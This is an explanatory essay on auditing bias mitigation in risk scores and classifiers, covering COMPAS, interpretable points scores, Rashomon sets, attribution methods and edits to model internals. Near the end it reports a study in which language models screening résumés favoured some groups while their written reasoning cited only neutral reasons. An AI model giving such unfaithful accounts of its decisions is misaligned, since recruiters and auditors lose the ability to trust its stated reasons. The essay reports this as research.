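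Northpointe added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored does not have this access. In Wisconsin, for instance, the report a judge receives before sentencing must state that the company keeps the weighting of the factors secret.

The company was more successful on two technical points. COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score, which weakens their earlier suggestion that criminal history hardly matters.

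Northpointe also objected to the figure of 137 variables. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) says that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the questions identify a person's needs, such as treatment. Rudin and colleagues accepted in the rejoinder that the violent score uses no more than 26 questions. The figures of six and 26 may be compatible if the company counts a whole subscale as one input, but outsiders can't check this. The New Mexico study of 2026 still describes COMPAS as combining 137 questions into risk classifications.

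According to Northpointe, the COMPAS formula is an ordinary logistic regression, a weighted sum of a few transformed variables. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and publishing it would make it interpretable. Rudin and colleagues asked why courts would then need a company to supply it. They also welcomed Northpointe's effort to make the model public under a patent.

### What a public formula would not show

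The broadest objection came from Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who had earlier analysed the conflict between fairness measures. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, she agrees that transparency is fundamentally important but argues that a simple public formula is not enough, because algorithms in criminal justice inform decisions but do not make them, and no equation describes how a judge combines a risk score with the other information in a case.

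She also argued that when the data misrepresent the population, the resulting bias may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a black box, and that other disclosures may reveal more. Her examples were two studies, one of software that managed patients' health care and one of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In both, simple statistics for each group were enough to expose the problem.

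Rudin and colleagues replied that in many real cases a readable model makes bias much easier to detect. They doubted that ProPublica would have written its article if everyone had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. They added that transparency has other benefits, such as catching typing errors and protecting due process. They also disputed Chouldechova's warning that simplicity can come at the expense of fairness.

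Their example shows that a public formula can prevent a false accusation of bias, but Chouldechova's point was about real bias that goes unnoticed. Suppose a published rule adds one point for each earlier arrest, and the police patrol one neighbourhood twice as heavily as another. Two people who behave identically, one from each neighbourhood, will then get different scores. Nobody can see this from the rule, and a defendant who checks the sum will find it correct. Anyone who wants to detect the problem needs to know how the arrest data came about.

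The COMPAS data offer another example in her favour. Among people with medium or high scores, Rodà found that 65% of the men but only 52% of the women were arrested again. By this measure the score is too harsh on women, and seeing this required four counts for each sex but no knowledge of the formula.

### Judges as black boxes

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, supports the call for openness. But in an excerpt from his commentary in Duke Law's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*, he notes that many common risk tools are neither secret nor particularly complex, and that findings about one tool in one county may not apply to them. He sees a wider problem in other secret methods that police and courts use, such as facial recognition and the analysis of mixed DNA samples.

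Garrett also saw an irony in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge consulted a COMPAS score before sentencing him. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of the score, partly because the judge could disregard it, but the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did.

In their answer, Rudin and colleagues explained why that makes the advice hard to use. Suppose a judge sees a high score for a 20-year-old who has just joined a drug treatment programme. To adjust for the programme, she needs to know how much of the score comes from his age and how much from his record. If she cannot tell, she can either ignore the score or accept it more or less as it stands. The same difficulty arises with the current charge, which COMPAS leaves out of its general and violent scores. In Broward County, a man who was charged with kidnapping and had no record got the lowest score.

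Shawn Bushway, a criminologist at the RAND Corporation, criticised risk scores more generally. He argued that scores based on past crimes take little account of what people do to change their lives, and become less accurate as new treatment programmes come into use. Rudin and colleagues agreed, and said they had never wanted decisions to depend only on age and criminal history. They want judges to start from a public number and adjust it openly. One option is to let judges lower the estimated risk but never raise it. They argued that without any statistics, decisions would come from another black box, the judge's mind, and would be more biased and less consistent.

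The evidence gives some support to both sides. *Judging Risk* finds that judges in Virginia differ widely in how much they use the state's sentencing risk tool, which others have praised as a national model. This fits Rudin's view that judges are inconsistent. It also suggests that giving judges a well-regarded tool does not make them consistent, so publishing its formula may not either.

### Does the argument apply to bias mitigation?

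Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, since less flawed tools exist. Rudin and colleagues responded that this may be obvious to experts on criminal justice but not to others. They complained that much of the research on algorithmic fairness had grown out of ProPublica's article and that "almost none of this literature considers model transparency or interpretability", but they gave no count to support this. They used "transparency" to mean that people can read the model itself, so a team that published every changed decision of a neural network would still not meet their standard.

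Their target is the finished model, not the change from one model to another. Two small published rules show how much of the argument carries over to mitigation. Suppose a court calls defendants high risk if they have at least 3 points:

| | Original rule | Mitigated rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Each earlier offence, up to three | 1 point | 1 point |

A 22-year-old with one earlier offence has 3 points under the original rule and 2 under the mitigated one, so mitigation moves him out of the high-risk class. A 40-year-old with three offences has 3 points under both. Either of them can work this out in seconds and see that the court made the change by giving less weight to youth. The case for procedural fairness applies here in full, provided that the court publishes both rules.

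The rules alone do not show how many people changed class, or whether the gap between Black and white defendants narrowed. Both depend on how many defendants in each group are under 25 with exactly one earlier offence, because only their class changes. A court would have to publish those counts separately. The counts would not help a defendant who suspects a typing error in his file.

When Northpointe accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing a simple model with a simple method, they answered that only the complexity of the model matters, whatever algorithm produced it. This is right for a defendant checking a score, but someone who wants to know whether a mitigation method works also needs the procedure and its settings. A pre-processing or in-processing method is part of the algorithm that produces the model. A team could arrive at the mitigated rule above by reweighing its data, adding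 a fairness penalty, or retraining on newer records without any mitigation, and the published rule would be the same in each case.

Post-processing is different because the intervention remains visible in the final decision rule. If a lender publishes its scoring formula and states that the threshold is 0.45 for women and 0.5 for men, a woman with a score of 0.48 knows that she got the loan but would have been refused under a common threshold of 0.5. If the method flips some decisions at random, however, she cannot predict her result even from a full description of the method. She could check it afterwards only if the lender also kept a record of the random draw.

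The reconstruction of COMPAS also shows why auditors should be careful with modelling assumptions. ProPublica and Rudin's team used largely the same records but reached opposite conclusions about race, mainly because they made different assumptions about age. An auditor who runs a regression to test whether mitigation changed decisions because of race could also go wrong by handling age poorly, for instance by sorting people into three wide age bands. The auditor can count the changed decisions without such assumptions, but needs them to explain why the decisions changed.

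## Would an interpretable model show what mitigation did?

Suppose a lender publishes a score that gives 2 points for a steady job, 1 for having no arrears and 1 for a long-held address. It accepts anyone with at least 3 points. Recent immigrants seldom have a long-held address, so the lender drops that item and lowers the threshold to 2 points to narrow the gap in acceptance rates. Three yes-or-no items allow eight profiles, and anyone can work out whether each is accepted before and after the change.

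| Steady job | No arrears | Long-held address | Original score | Mitigated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 4, accept | 3, accept |
| yes | yes | no | 3, accept | 3, accept |
| yes | no | yes | 3, accept | 2, accept |
| yes | no | no | 2, reject | 2, **accept** |
| no | yes | yes | 2, reject | 1, reject |
| no | yes | no | 1, reject | 1, reject |
| no | no | yes | 1, reject | 0, reject |
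| no | no | no | 0, reject | 0, reject |

The decision changes for only one profile. People with a steady job, arrears and a recent address used to be refused and now get a loan. The table also shows that the new rule accepts everyone with a steady job and nobody else. Arrears therefore no longer affect any decision, which the lender may not have intended.

If 10% of recent immigrants and 4% of other applicants fit the changed profile, the gap in acceptance rates narrows by 6 percentage points.

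If both models were black boxes, an auditor would have to run them on a sample of people and compare the decisions. If 30 of 1,000 decisions differ, the estimated share of changed decisions is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 4%. A sample of that size also has a 37% chance of including nobody with a profile that one applicant in 1,000 has. The auditor would then have to infer which features caused the changes, much as Rudin's team inferred the role of age in COMPAS.

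### Longer formulas

Part of the advantage comes from the small size of the example, since an auditor who can query a black box freely could run the same eight profiles through it. RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending, has 43 features. Even if each feature were yes-or-no, there would be nearly nine trillion possible profiles, too many to list for any kind of model.

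A long formula can also mislead readers. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, collected 78 possible replacements for RisCanvi, all points scores with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. The weights varied widely, yet two scores picked at random agreed about a random prisoner 91% of the time. Someone who compared only the weights could easily overestimate how many decisions would change, so reports on long scores should include the number of changed decisions as well as the formulas before and after mitigation.

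### The Rashomon set

The 78 scores all belong to one Rashomon set, meaning all models of a given kind whose error lies within a small margin of the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same murder. In symbols:

R(H, ε, S) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε }

H is the class of models considered, for example all points scores with whole-number weights. S is the data, L(h) is the share of people in S whom model h misclassifies, h* is the model in H with the fewest errors, and ε is the extra error allowed. If the best points score misclassifies 28% of people and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every points score that misclassifies at most 29%.

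Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains simple models. The argument treats models as points in a space, where models that give similar outputs lie close together:

1. Take a broad family of complicated models that includes a smaller family of simple ones.
2. Assume that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. For example, a shallow decision tree can often imitate a deeper one.
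3. Fit as many separate balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set of the complicated family.
4. The model at the centre of each ball has a simple neighbour within δ, so each ball contains a simple model. The Rashomon set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls.

If the set is too small to hold a ball, or if the simple family imitates the complicated one badly, the argument guarantees nothing.

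Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set of models that perform about equally well should be large for problems such as lending and reoffending, where outcomes are partly random. A complicated model tends to fit random patterns in its training data and then does worse on new people, so the developer restricts the search to simpler kinds of model. A larger fraction of these perform about equally well. The proofs of these effects cover only specific cases.

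### Does readability cost accuracy?

Breiman wrote in 2001 that accuracy generally requires more complex methods, and he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging an algorithm from 1984, which builds a tree one split at a time and never optimises the whole tree. Current algorithms search for the best small tree and find it within minutes. Rudin also counts more models as simple, including additive models, which fit a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. In such a model, risk can fall with age and then level off, which a single weight for age cannot express.

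The main example in the 2024 article is a loan-default dataset with 23 features. The credit-scoring company FICO released it for a competition on explaining black-box models, and the organisers did not expect an interpretable model to be accurate enough.

| Model | Accuracy on new data |
| --- | --- |
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
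| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Additive risk model with two layers (interpretable) | 73.8% |

A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. Results varied by about 2 points between test sets, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Rudin and colleagues conclude that many problems whose data fit in a table of rows and columns have no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

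The Catalan study is a useful check because it comes from a different team, although it used a method for building points scores that Rudin had helped to develop. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. Singh and Castillo trained both kinds of model on people released from prison earlier and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that the model classifies correctly.

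| | Balanced accuracy, training data | Balanced accuracy, 2019 releases | Largest gap in false positive rates, training data | Largest gap, 2019 releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBoost | 78.1% | 70.7% | 17.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Points score | 75.8% | 70.0% | 30.1 points | 2.5 points |

CatBoost's accuracy advantage nearly vanished on people outside the training data, as Rudin's theory predicts. The fairness figures are less reliable. The points score had a much larger gap than CatBoost on the training data but a much smaller one on people released in 2019, so its good result may not hold for prisoners released the next year.

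A simple, readable model can still perform poorly. RisCanvi is a logistic regression, which a person could in principle read, but it missed 84% of the people in the 2019 group who reoffended.

### Searching for a fairer score

A developer can search a Rashomon set, a set of models that are about equally accurate, for one that treats groups more equally. To calculate how much this could achieve, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, started with the most accurate predictions they could make and reversed the least certain ones until the groups' acceptance rates matched. This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit and on a health dataset, and by just over two points on Adult. A model picked at random from the Rashomon set was much less fair than the fairest one, so a developer has to search deliberately for a fairer model.

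But their "models" are lists of decisions with no formula behind them, and many of those lists would be impossible to reproduce with a readable rule. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, restricted the search to readable models. Their program solves this problem:

minimise (rate for group 1 − rate for group 2), subject to:

- the score has at most α non-zero weights
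- its error is at most L(h*) + ε

Running the search in the opposite direction gives the largest possible difference, so the two runs together give the full range. The table shows the average range, in percentage points, for scores that predict whether credit card clients in Taiwan will default. A negative number means the score predicts default more often for women than for men.

| Margin | Up to 15 weights | Up to 9 weights |
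| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 | no such score |
| 5% | −18.5 to +7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to +12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to +13.7 | −17.6 to +5.3 |

Each margin is a percentage of the gap in errors between the best score and a rule that gives everyone the most common prediction. If the best score makes 80 errors on a training sample of 500 people and the rule makes 110, a 1% margin allows 80.3 errors, so only scores tied with the best one qualify. Even among scores this close to the best, the difference between women and men ranged over about 22 points.

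With 15 weights, a developer could therefore usually remove the gap with almost no loss of training accuracy. With nine weights and a margin of 5% or 10%, even the score most favourable to women predicted default more often for them than for men, on average across five samples. Langlade and colleagues call this discrimination certifiably inevitable under those limits, but the averages don't support so strong a claim. At the 10% margin, the most favourable result averaged −0.9 points with a standard deviation of 10.8, so at least one sample must have allowed a score without that bias.

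The conflict was sharper on COMPAS. Some scores with only five weights were within the 20% margin, but even the fairest of them predicted reoffending, on average, 18.7 percentage points more often for African Americans than for everyone else. A developer who insists on a very short formula may therefore have to give up some accuracy or accept a wider gap. All these ranges were measured on training samples of 500 people, and the gaps could be different for people outside those samples.

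In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo searched within a margin of one percentage point and reduced the largest gap in error rates to about 5 points on the 2019 releases. The search added little, since the ordinary points score already had average gaps of 2.5 percentage points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates.

They also suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns. Compared with the ordinary points score, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Each assessment comes from one readable formula, but a prisoner would need all 78 to check that it gave the lowest result.

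### The theorem that simplicity creates inequity

The narrower ranges for shorter scores fit an older theoretical result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that anyone who simplifies a score gives up both efficiency and equity that a more detailed score could have delivered. Their proof concerns an institution that ranks applicants and admits the top share. It rests on these assumptions:

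1. Each applicant has a true value f(x), such as the chance of finishing a degree. It depends only on the applicant's features x, so two people with the same features have the same value whichever group they belong to.
2. Group D is disadvantaged relative to group A. Whenever f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A members to D members is higher among people with features x than among people with features x′.
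3. Different sets of applicants do not have equal average values by coincidence.
4. A simple score sorts applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average true value, and at least one cell mixes people whose true values differ.

Efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D. By the theorem, every simple score has an alternative that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number. A more general version also covers scores that ignore group membership and give people with different true values the same score. These include points scores, if the institution ranks each total by the average true value of the people who have it.

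One of their examples is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and D. Strong essays come from 60 applicants in A but only 30 in D. Of the applicants with strong essays, 90% would finish the degree, compared with 50% of the others. Without the essays, the college cannot tell applicants apart, so it fills its 30 places by lot. On average, half the students come from D and 68% finish. If the college reads the essays and admits the 30 applicants from D with strong ones, all its students come from D and 90% finish. It could fill any further places by lot and never have a smaller share of students from D, or a smaller share who finish, than it would without the essays.

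Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Group membership adds no information about an applicant if the college reads essays, but it becomes informative if the college doesn't, because 74% of all applicants from A would finish and only 62% of those from D. A college that cares only about completion then gains by preferring A. They cite a field experiment in which racial gaps in invitations to interview grew after rules forbade employers to ask about criminal records.

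Dropping the address item from the lender's score is a simplification of this kind. If a long-held address predicts repayment, immigrant status becomes a stand-in for the missing item, and a lender that cares only about repayment has a new reason to use that status.

However, the theorem does not imply that the most detailed ranking is best. If the college gives its 90 places to the 90 applicants with strong essays, a third of its students come from D, compared with half under the lottery. The alternative that improves both measures puts strong applicants from D ahead of equally strong ones from A, so it openly uses group membership. The law may forbid this if the group is a protected attribute.

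### Rudin's reply

In their 2020 rejoinder to Chouldechova and others, Rudin and colleagues objected that Kleinberg and Mullainathan "overlook the Rashomon set entirely". They read f as a complicated model that somebody has already trained, and the theorem as a result about attempts to approximate it. A practitioner could instead start again and choose an accurate, simple and fair model from the Rashomon set.

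This does not refute the theorem, because f is the applicants' true value, not a trained model. A fairer simple model from the Rashomon set still gives the same score to people with different true values, so if it meets the other assumptions, it too has an alternative that is better on both measures. Choosing a good simple model can therefore reduce the loss but not remove it.

The reply is stronger as practical advice. Lenders know only who repaid, not the true values, and the theorem sets no minimum size for the improvement. In noisy data, the better alternative may be impossible to find, or the improvement may be too small to notice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan themselves add that machine learning methods routinely simplify to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. Many black-box models therefore also group people with different true values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer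 those models.

A rule can be readable without being "simple" in the theorem's sense. The improved admission rule in the college example fits in one sentence: admit applicants from D with strong essays first, then draw lots. A team that uses a readable model can respond to the theorem by adding an item or a condition and checking whether both measures improve.

### Changing an existing model as little as possible

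A lender that already has a tested model may not want to replace it. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, therefore try to make the change readable instead of the whole model. For an original model f, they look for a mitigated model g that is as accurate as possible under two limits:

- fairness of g ≥ τ
- share of people for whom g and f decide differently ≤ p

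With p = 0, g must decide exactly as f does. With p = 1, the problem becomes ordinary bias mitigation.

Their algorithm, COMMOD, solves a looser version of this problem. It multiplies the original score by a factor r(x) that depends on the person's features:

new score = σ( r(x) × ln( s / (1 − s) ) )

Here s is the original score. The logarithm is positive for scores above 0.5 and negative for scores below it, and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and only a negative factor changes the decision. For someone with a score of 0.62, a factor of 0.5 gives 0.56, which is still an acceptance, and a factor of −0.5 gives 0.44, a refusal.

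The factor is a weighted sum of a few "concepts", and each concept is a weighted sum of a few features, so a person can trace how each feature affects the change. During training, the algorithm minimises:

prediction error − λ₁ × adversary's error + λ₂ × (r − 1)² + λ₃ × complexity of the concepts

As in adversarial debiasing, the adversary is trained to predict the protected attribute, here from the adjusted score. The third term keeps the factor close to 1, and the last term penalises concepts that use many features or overlap. COMMOD needs the protected attribute for training but not for later decisions.

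Di Gennaro and colleagues tested COMMOD on COMPAS and on a dataset about law students, with race as the protected attribute and logistic regression as the original model. At similar levels of accuracy and fairness, COMMOD changed fewer decisions than three other methods, except among the least fair models, where the methods differed little. In one COMPAS example with two concepts, one mainly reflected older age and the other a particular category of crime. The ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates rose from 60% to 78%, accuracy fell from 66% to 62%, and 8% of decisions changed.

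Accuracy fell by 4 points when only 8% of decisions changed, so about three-quarters of the changes must have replaced a correct decision with an incorrect one, judged by the recorded outcomes.

Closing the gap with the fewest changes can also mean levelling down. In the earlier example of 600 men and 400 women, the option with the fewest changes accepts 80 more women. Now suppose the original model accepts 50 of 100 men and 270 of 900 women. The rates are again 50% and 30%, but a lender can close the gap by rejecting 20 of the accepted men, whereas raising the women's rate to 50% would take 180 new acceptances.

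The evidence for readability is indirect, because no lenders or defendants took part in the tests. The team measured how many features each concept used and how much the concepts overlapped. It also trained small decision trees to predict whose decision had changed, and these did better for COMMOD than for two rival methods. If the original model is a black box, COMMOD can show why a score changed from 0.62 to 0.44, but not why it was originally 0.62.

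### What the formula leaves out

Rudin limits the claim of equal accuracy to noisy problems. Loan default is noisy because even someone who knows everything in a borrower's file cannot be certain whether the borrower will default. Identifying a chair in a photograph does not involve that uncertainty. Complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks, and the theory gives no reason to expect a seven-part decision tree to match them there. A company that screens job applicants by video might therefore not find an interpretable replacement for its model.

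Even for tabular data, a readable formula does not show whether the labels it was trained on are right. In Catalonia, a former prisoner may return to prison for a crime committed before the first sentence, so a return does not always mean a new offence. A score trained on all returns to prison would therefore use some wrong labels, but its weights would be just as easy to read. Singh and Castillo instead worked with researchers at the justice department to turn the legal definition of reoffending into a labelling program, which they corrected until its labels matched the experts'.

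An interpretable model also does not show who is missing from the data. In Catalonia, a person counts as a non-reoffender only after five years. For 2015 to 2018, the training data therefore included only people who had already reoffended. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019. Singh and Castillo name the missing non-reoffenders as one reason why taking the lowest of many scores improved the results.

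The lender with the points score has the same difficulty. Under the original rule, nobody with a job, arrears and a recent address got a loan, so the lender has no record of whether such people repay. Comparing the two formulas shows that these are exactly the people mitigation affects, but the lender can find out whether they repay only by lending to them.

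## Can explanations of a black box show what mitigation did?

Some tasks may have no interpretable model that works well enough. Large neural networks flag hateful comments, and employers use language models to screen résumés. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, produced after training, of why such a black box gave an output. Comparing explanations from before and after mitigation might show what mitigation changed in the model.

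### How an attribution method works

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest version is occlusion. If a model gives the comment "That Muslim baker is an idiot" an 80% probability of being toxic, occlusion deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far that probability falls.

| Deleted word | Probability without it | Attribution |
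| --- | --- | --- |
| idiot | 15% | 65 points |
| Muslim | 60% | 20 points |
| baker | 81% | −1 point |

The insult matters most, but the model also rates the comment as more toxic because it mentions a Muslim.

Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, while gradient methods also need its internals because they calculate how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. A third approach trains a small, readable model to imitate the black box and uses that model as the explanation.

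If the attribution for "Muslim" falls from 20 points to 5 after mitigation, we must assume two things to conclude that the mitigated model treats comments about Muslims more fairly. The attributions must describe both models accurately, and a smaller attribution must mean fairer treatment.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell which group she is in.

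This is a bigger problem when an auditor wants to measure a change, because that takes two explanations and both can be wrong. Suppose mitigation changes 9% of decisions, about the smallest share that the FRAME study found on Adult. The auditor compares an imitation of the original model with an imitation of the mitigated one, and each imitation matches its own model's decisions for 90% of people. Depending on where the errors fall, the two imitations could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 29% of people.

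An imitation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race could match most of the predictions but wrongly suggest that the model flagged a defendant because he is Black. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake with its regression on COMPAS. She would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

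Rudin's argument works against imitations presented as substitutes for the model. It is weaker against occlusion, because the score did fall from 80% to 60% without the word "Muslim", even if this leaves most of the calculation unexplained. She accepts that summaries can be useful, and researchers can test whether a summary is good enough for a particular job.

### What a low attribution proves

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) collected claims about explanations and fairness from 175 articles. Some articles claimed only that explanations make AI fairer, without saying for whom or in what sense. Others claimed that explanations help people detect unfairness, find its source or reduce it. The survey found that many claims were vague, gave no ethical basis for their idea of fairness, or overstated what the methods can do.

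A low attribution for sex or race is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity, as Deck and colleagues point out, though it is commonly mistaken for proof of it. A lender's model can ignore sex and still accept women at a lower rate than men because it relies on occupation. Conversely, a lender might try to narrow that gap by lowering the threshold to 0.45 for women and keeping it at 0.5 for men, which makes its decisions depend on sex. An auditor who looked only at the attribution for sex would see it rise from zero and might conclude that mitigation had introduced discrimination. Whether the lender may use sex in this way is a legal and ethical question that an auditor cannot settle from attributions.

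Deck and colleagues also warn that explanations can make an unfair model look fair.

### Three tests on hate speech

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested how useful attributions are for fairness by applying 16 versions of attribution methods to models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. To measure the unfairness of a prediction, they replaced the word for one group with words for others and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. If the comment about the baker gets 80% with "Muslim", 62% with "Christian" and 76% with "Jewish", the unfairness is 11 points, the difference between 80% and the 69% average of the other two.

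The first test was whether attributions can find biased predictions. The best methods, including occlusion and some gradient methods, did this well. The table compares one gradient method with two language models asked to judge whether a prediction relied on bias. The language model Qwen3-4B made all the predictions, on 4,000 comments that mention race.

| How the researchers flagged predictions | Number flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
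| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict of Qwen3-4B itself | 86 | 0.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Verdict of the larger GPT-OSS-120B | 399 | 4.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Half with the highest attributions for group words | 2,000 | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |

The half with the highest attributions contained about 98% of the measured unfairness, so attributions can narrow a search. They are less useful to an auditor who can swap the group words, because swapping measures the unfairness directly.

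Attributions did worse at selecting fair models. The team ranked original and mitigated versions of the same models by their average attribution for group words. No attribution method consistently did as well as the simpler approach of swapping the group words in a few hundred comments and ranking the models by the result. For the larger language models, that approach put the versions in exactly the right order.

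Wang and colleagues suggest that attributions from an original and a mitigated model are hard to compare, because mitigation changes how the model behaves and therefore changes the attributions. This matters most for reports on mitigation, which need that comparison. In the baker example, a fall from 20 points to 5 would be weak evidence that the model had become fairer. For gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates, neither approach predicted the ranking on new comments better than chance, which fits the earlier evidence on how much results depend on the test set.

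Attributions were more useful for reducing bias during training. The researchers added a penalty to the loss:

loss = prediction error + α × attribution for group words

The weight α works like λ in ordinary in-processing methods. The penalty narrowed several gaps, most consistently the gap in the share of toxic comments the model misses, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The older mitigation methods in the study each improved some fairness measures and worsened others. Occlusion remained reliable for finding biased predictions in the models trained with the penalty, but some other attribution methods became much less reliable. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the developer used attributions in training, and which kind.

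### Group information left inside a model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can also check whether they still contain information about the protected attribute. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained models to recognise five medical occupations from short biographies. They then froze the models' internals and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to guess each person's gender from them. The more often the probe is right, the more information about gender the model retains.

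The table shows four of the six models. The F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100, measure how well each model recognises the occupations of men and women.

| Mitigation | Gender guessed correctly | F1 score, men | F1 score, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.2% | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Gender-neutral names, titles and pronouns | 65.4% | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| Extra copies of the rarer gender in each occupation | 96.6% | 83.8 | 87.5 |
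| Penalty on overconfident predictions | 96.0% | 85.6 | 86.6 |

Neutral wording removed the most information about gender, yet the gap between men and women doubled from about 2 points to about 4, and both groups' scores fell. Penalizing overconfident predictions gave the smallest gap, although the probe could still predict gender correctly almost every time. The test set had only 1,000 biographies, so differences of a few points may be partly chance. The result shows that removing group information does not necessarily help anyone, but it does not show that neutral wording is harmful.

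Neutral wording can help when a model would otherwise use gender as a shortcut. Brandl and colleagues created an extreme training set in which all nurses and psychologists were women and all surgeons, dentists and physicians were men. Without mitigation, the F1 score was 45.9 for men and 34.6 for women. Neutral wording raised both scores to about 82.

The study also compared the words each model relied on with the words human annotators marked as relevant. For the model with the smallest gap, 49% of the annotators' words were among its most important ones, compared with 52% for the original model. Across all the methods, fairer models did not have better explanations, and models trained to give better explanations were not fairer, so a sensible-looking explanation is poor evidence that mitigation worked.

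### Language models that screen job applicants

A language model can also write out its reasons before it gives an answer. This kind of explanation seems especially convenient because anyone can read it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such explanations in hiring decisions. They gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the candidate. To mitigate bias, they instructed the models not to discriminate, using four wordings of the instruction.

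In simple tests, the instruction worked, with nearly equal interview rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For the model Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps persisted after the researchers removed the language about diversity from one company's description, so that language was not the only cause.

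The effects were hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The written reasoning showed none of this. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. Even in these cases the model gave only neutral reasons, so a recruiter reading them would have seen no sign that the instruction had failed.

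### Editing the model's internals

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the information about race and gender from the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. The edit works as follows:

1. Run the model on artificial texts about people from two groups, and average the points for each group.
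2. Find the direction u that leads from one average to the other, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies.
3. Calculate b, the position halfway between the two averages along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move each point v to the halfway position:

new v = v − (position of v along u − b) × u

If the averages for the two groups lie at 1 and 3 along the direction u, the halfway position is 2. A point at 2.7 moves back by 0.7, and its position in every direction at right angles to u stays the same. Once every point is at 2 along u, the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

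In the four open models that the researchers edited, the gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. When the only clue was a college, models had favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly removed this preference too.

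The résumé and biography tests measured different things, so these results don't contradict the finding that removing information about gender from the biographies didn't narrow the gap. The paired résumés differed only in their signs of race or gender, so any gap between them had to come from those signs. The biographies of real men and women differ in many other ways, and deleting pronouns leaves those differences in place. An employer could therefore use the edit to stop a model from treating otherwise identical candidates differently, and still interview men and women at unequal rates.

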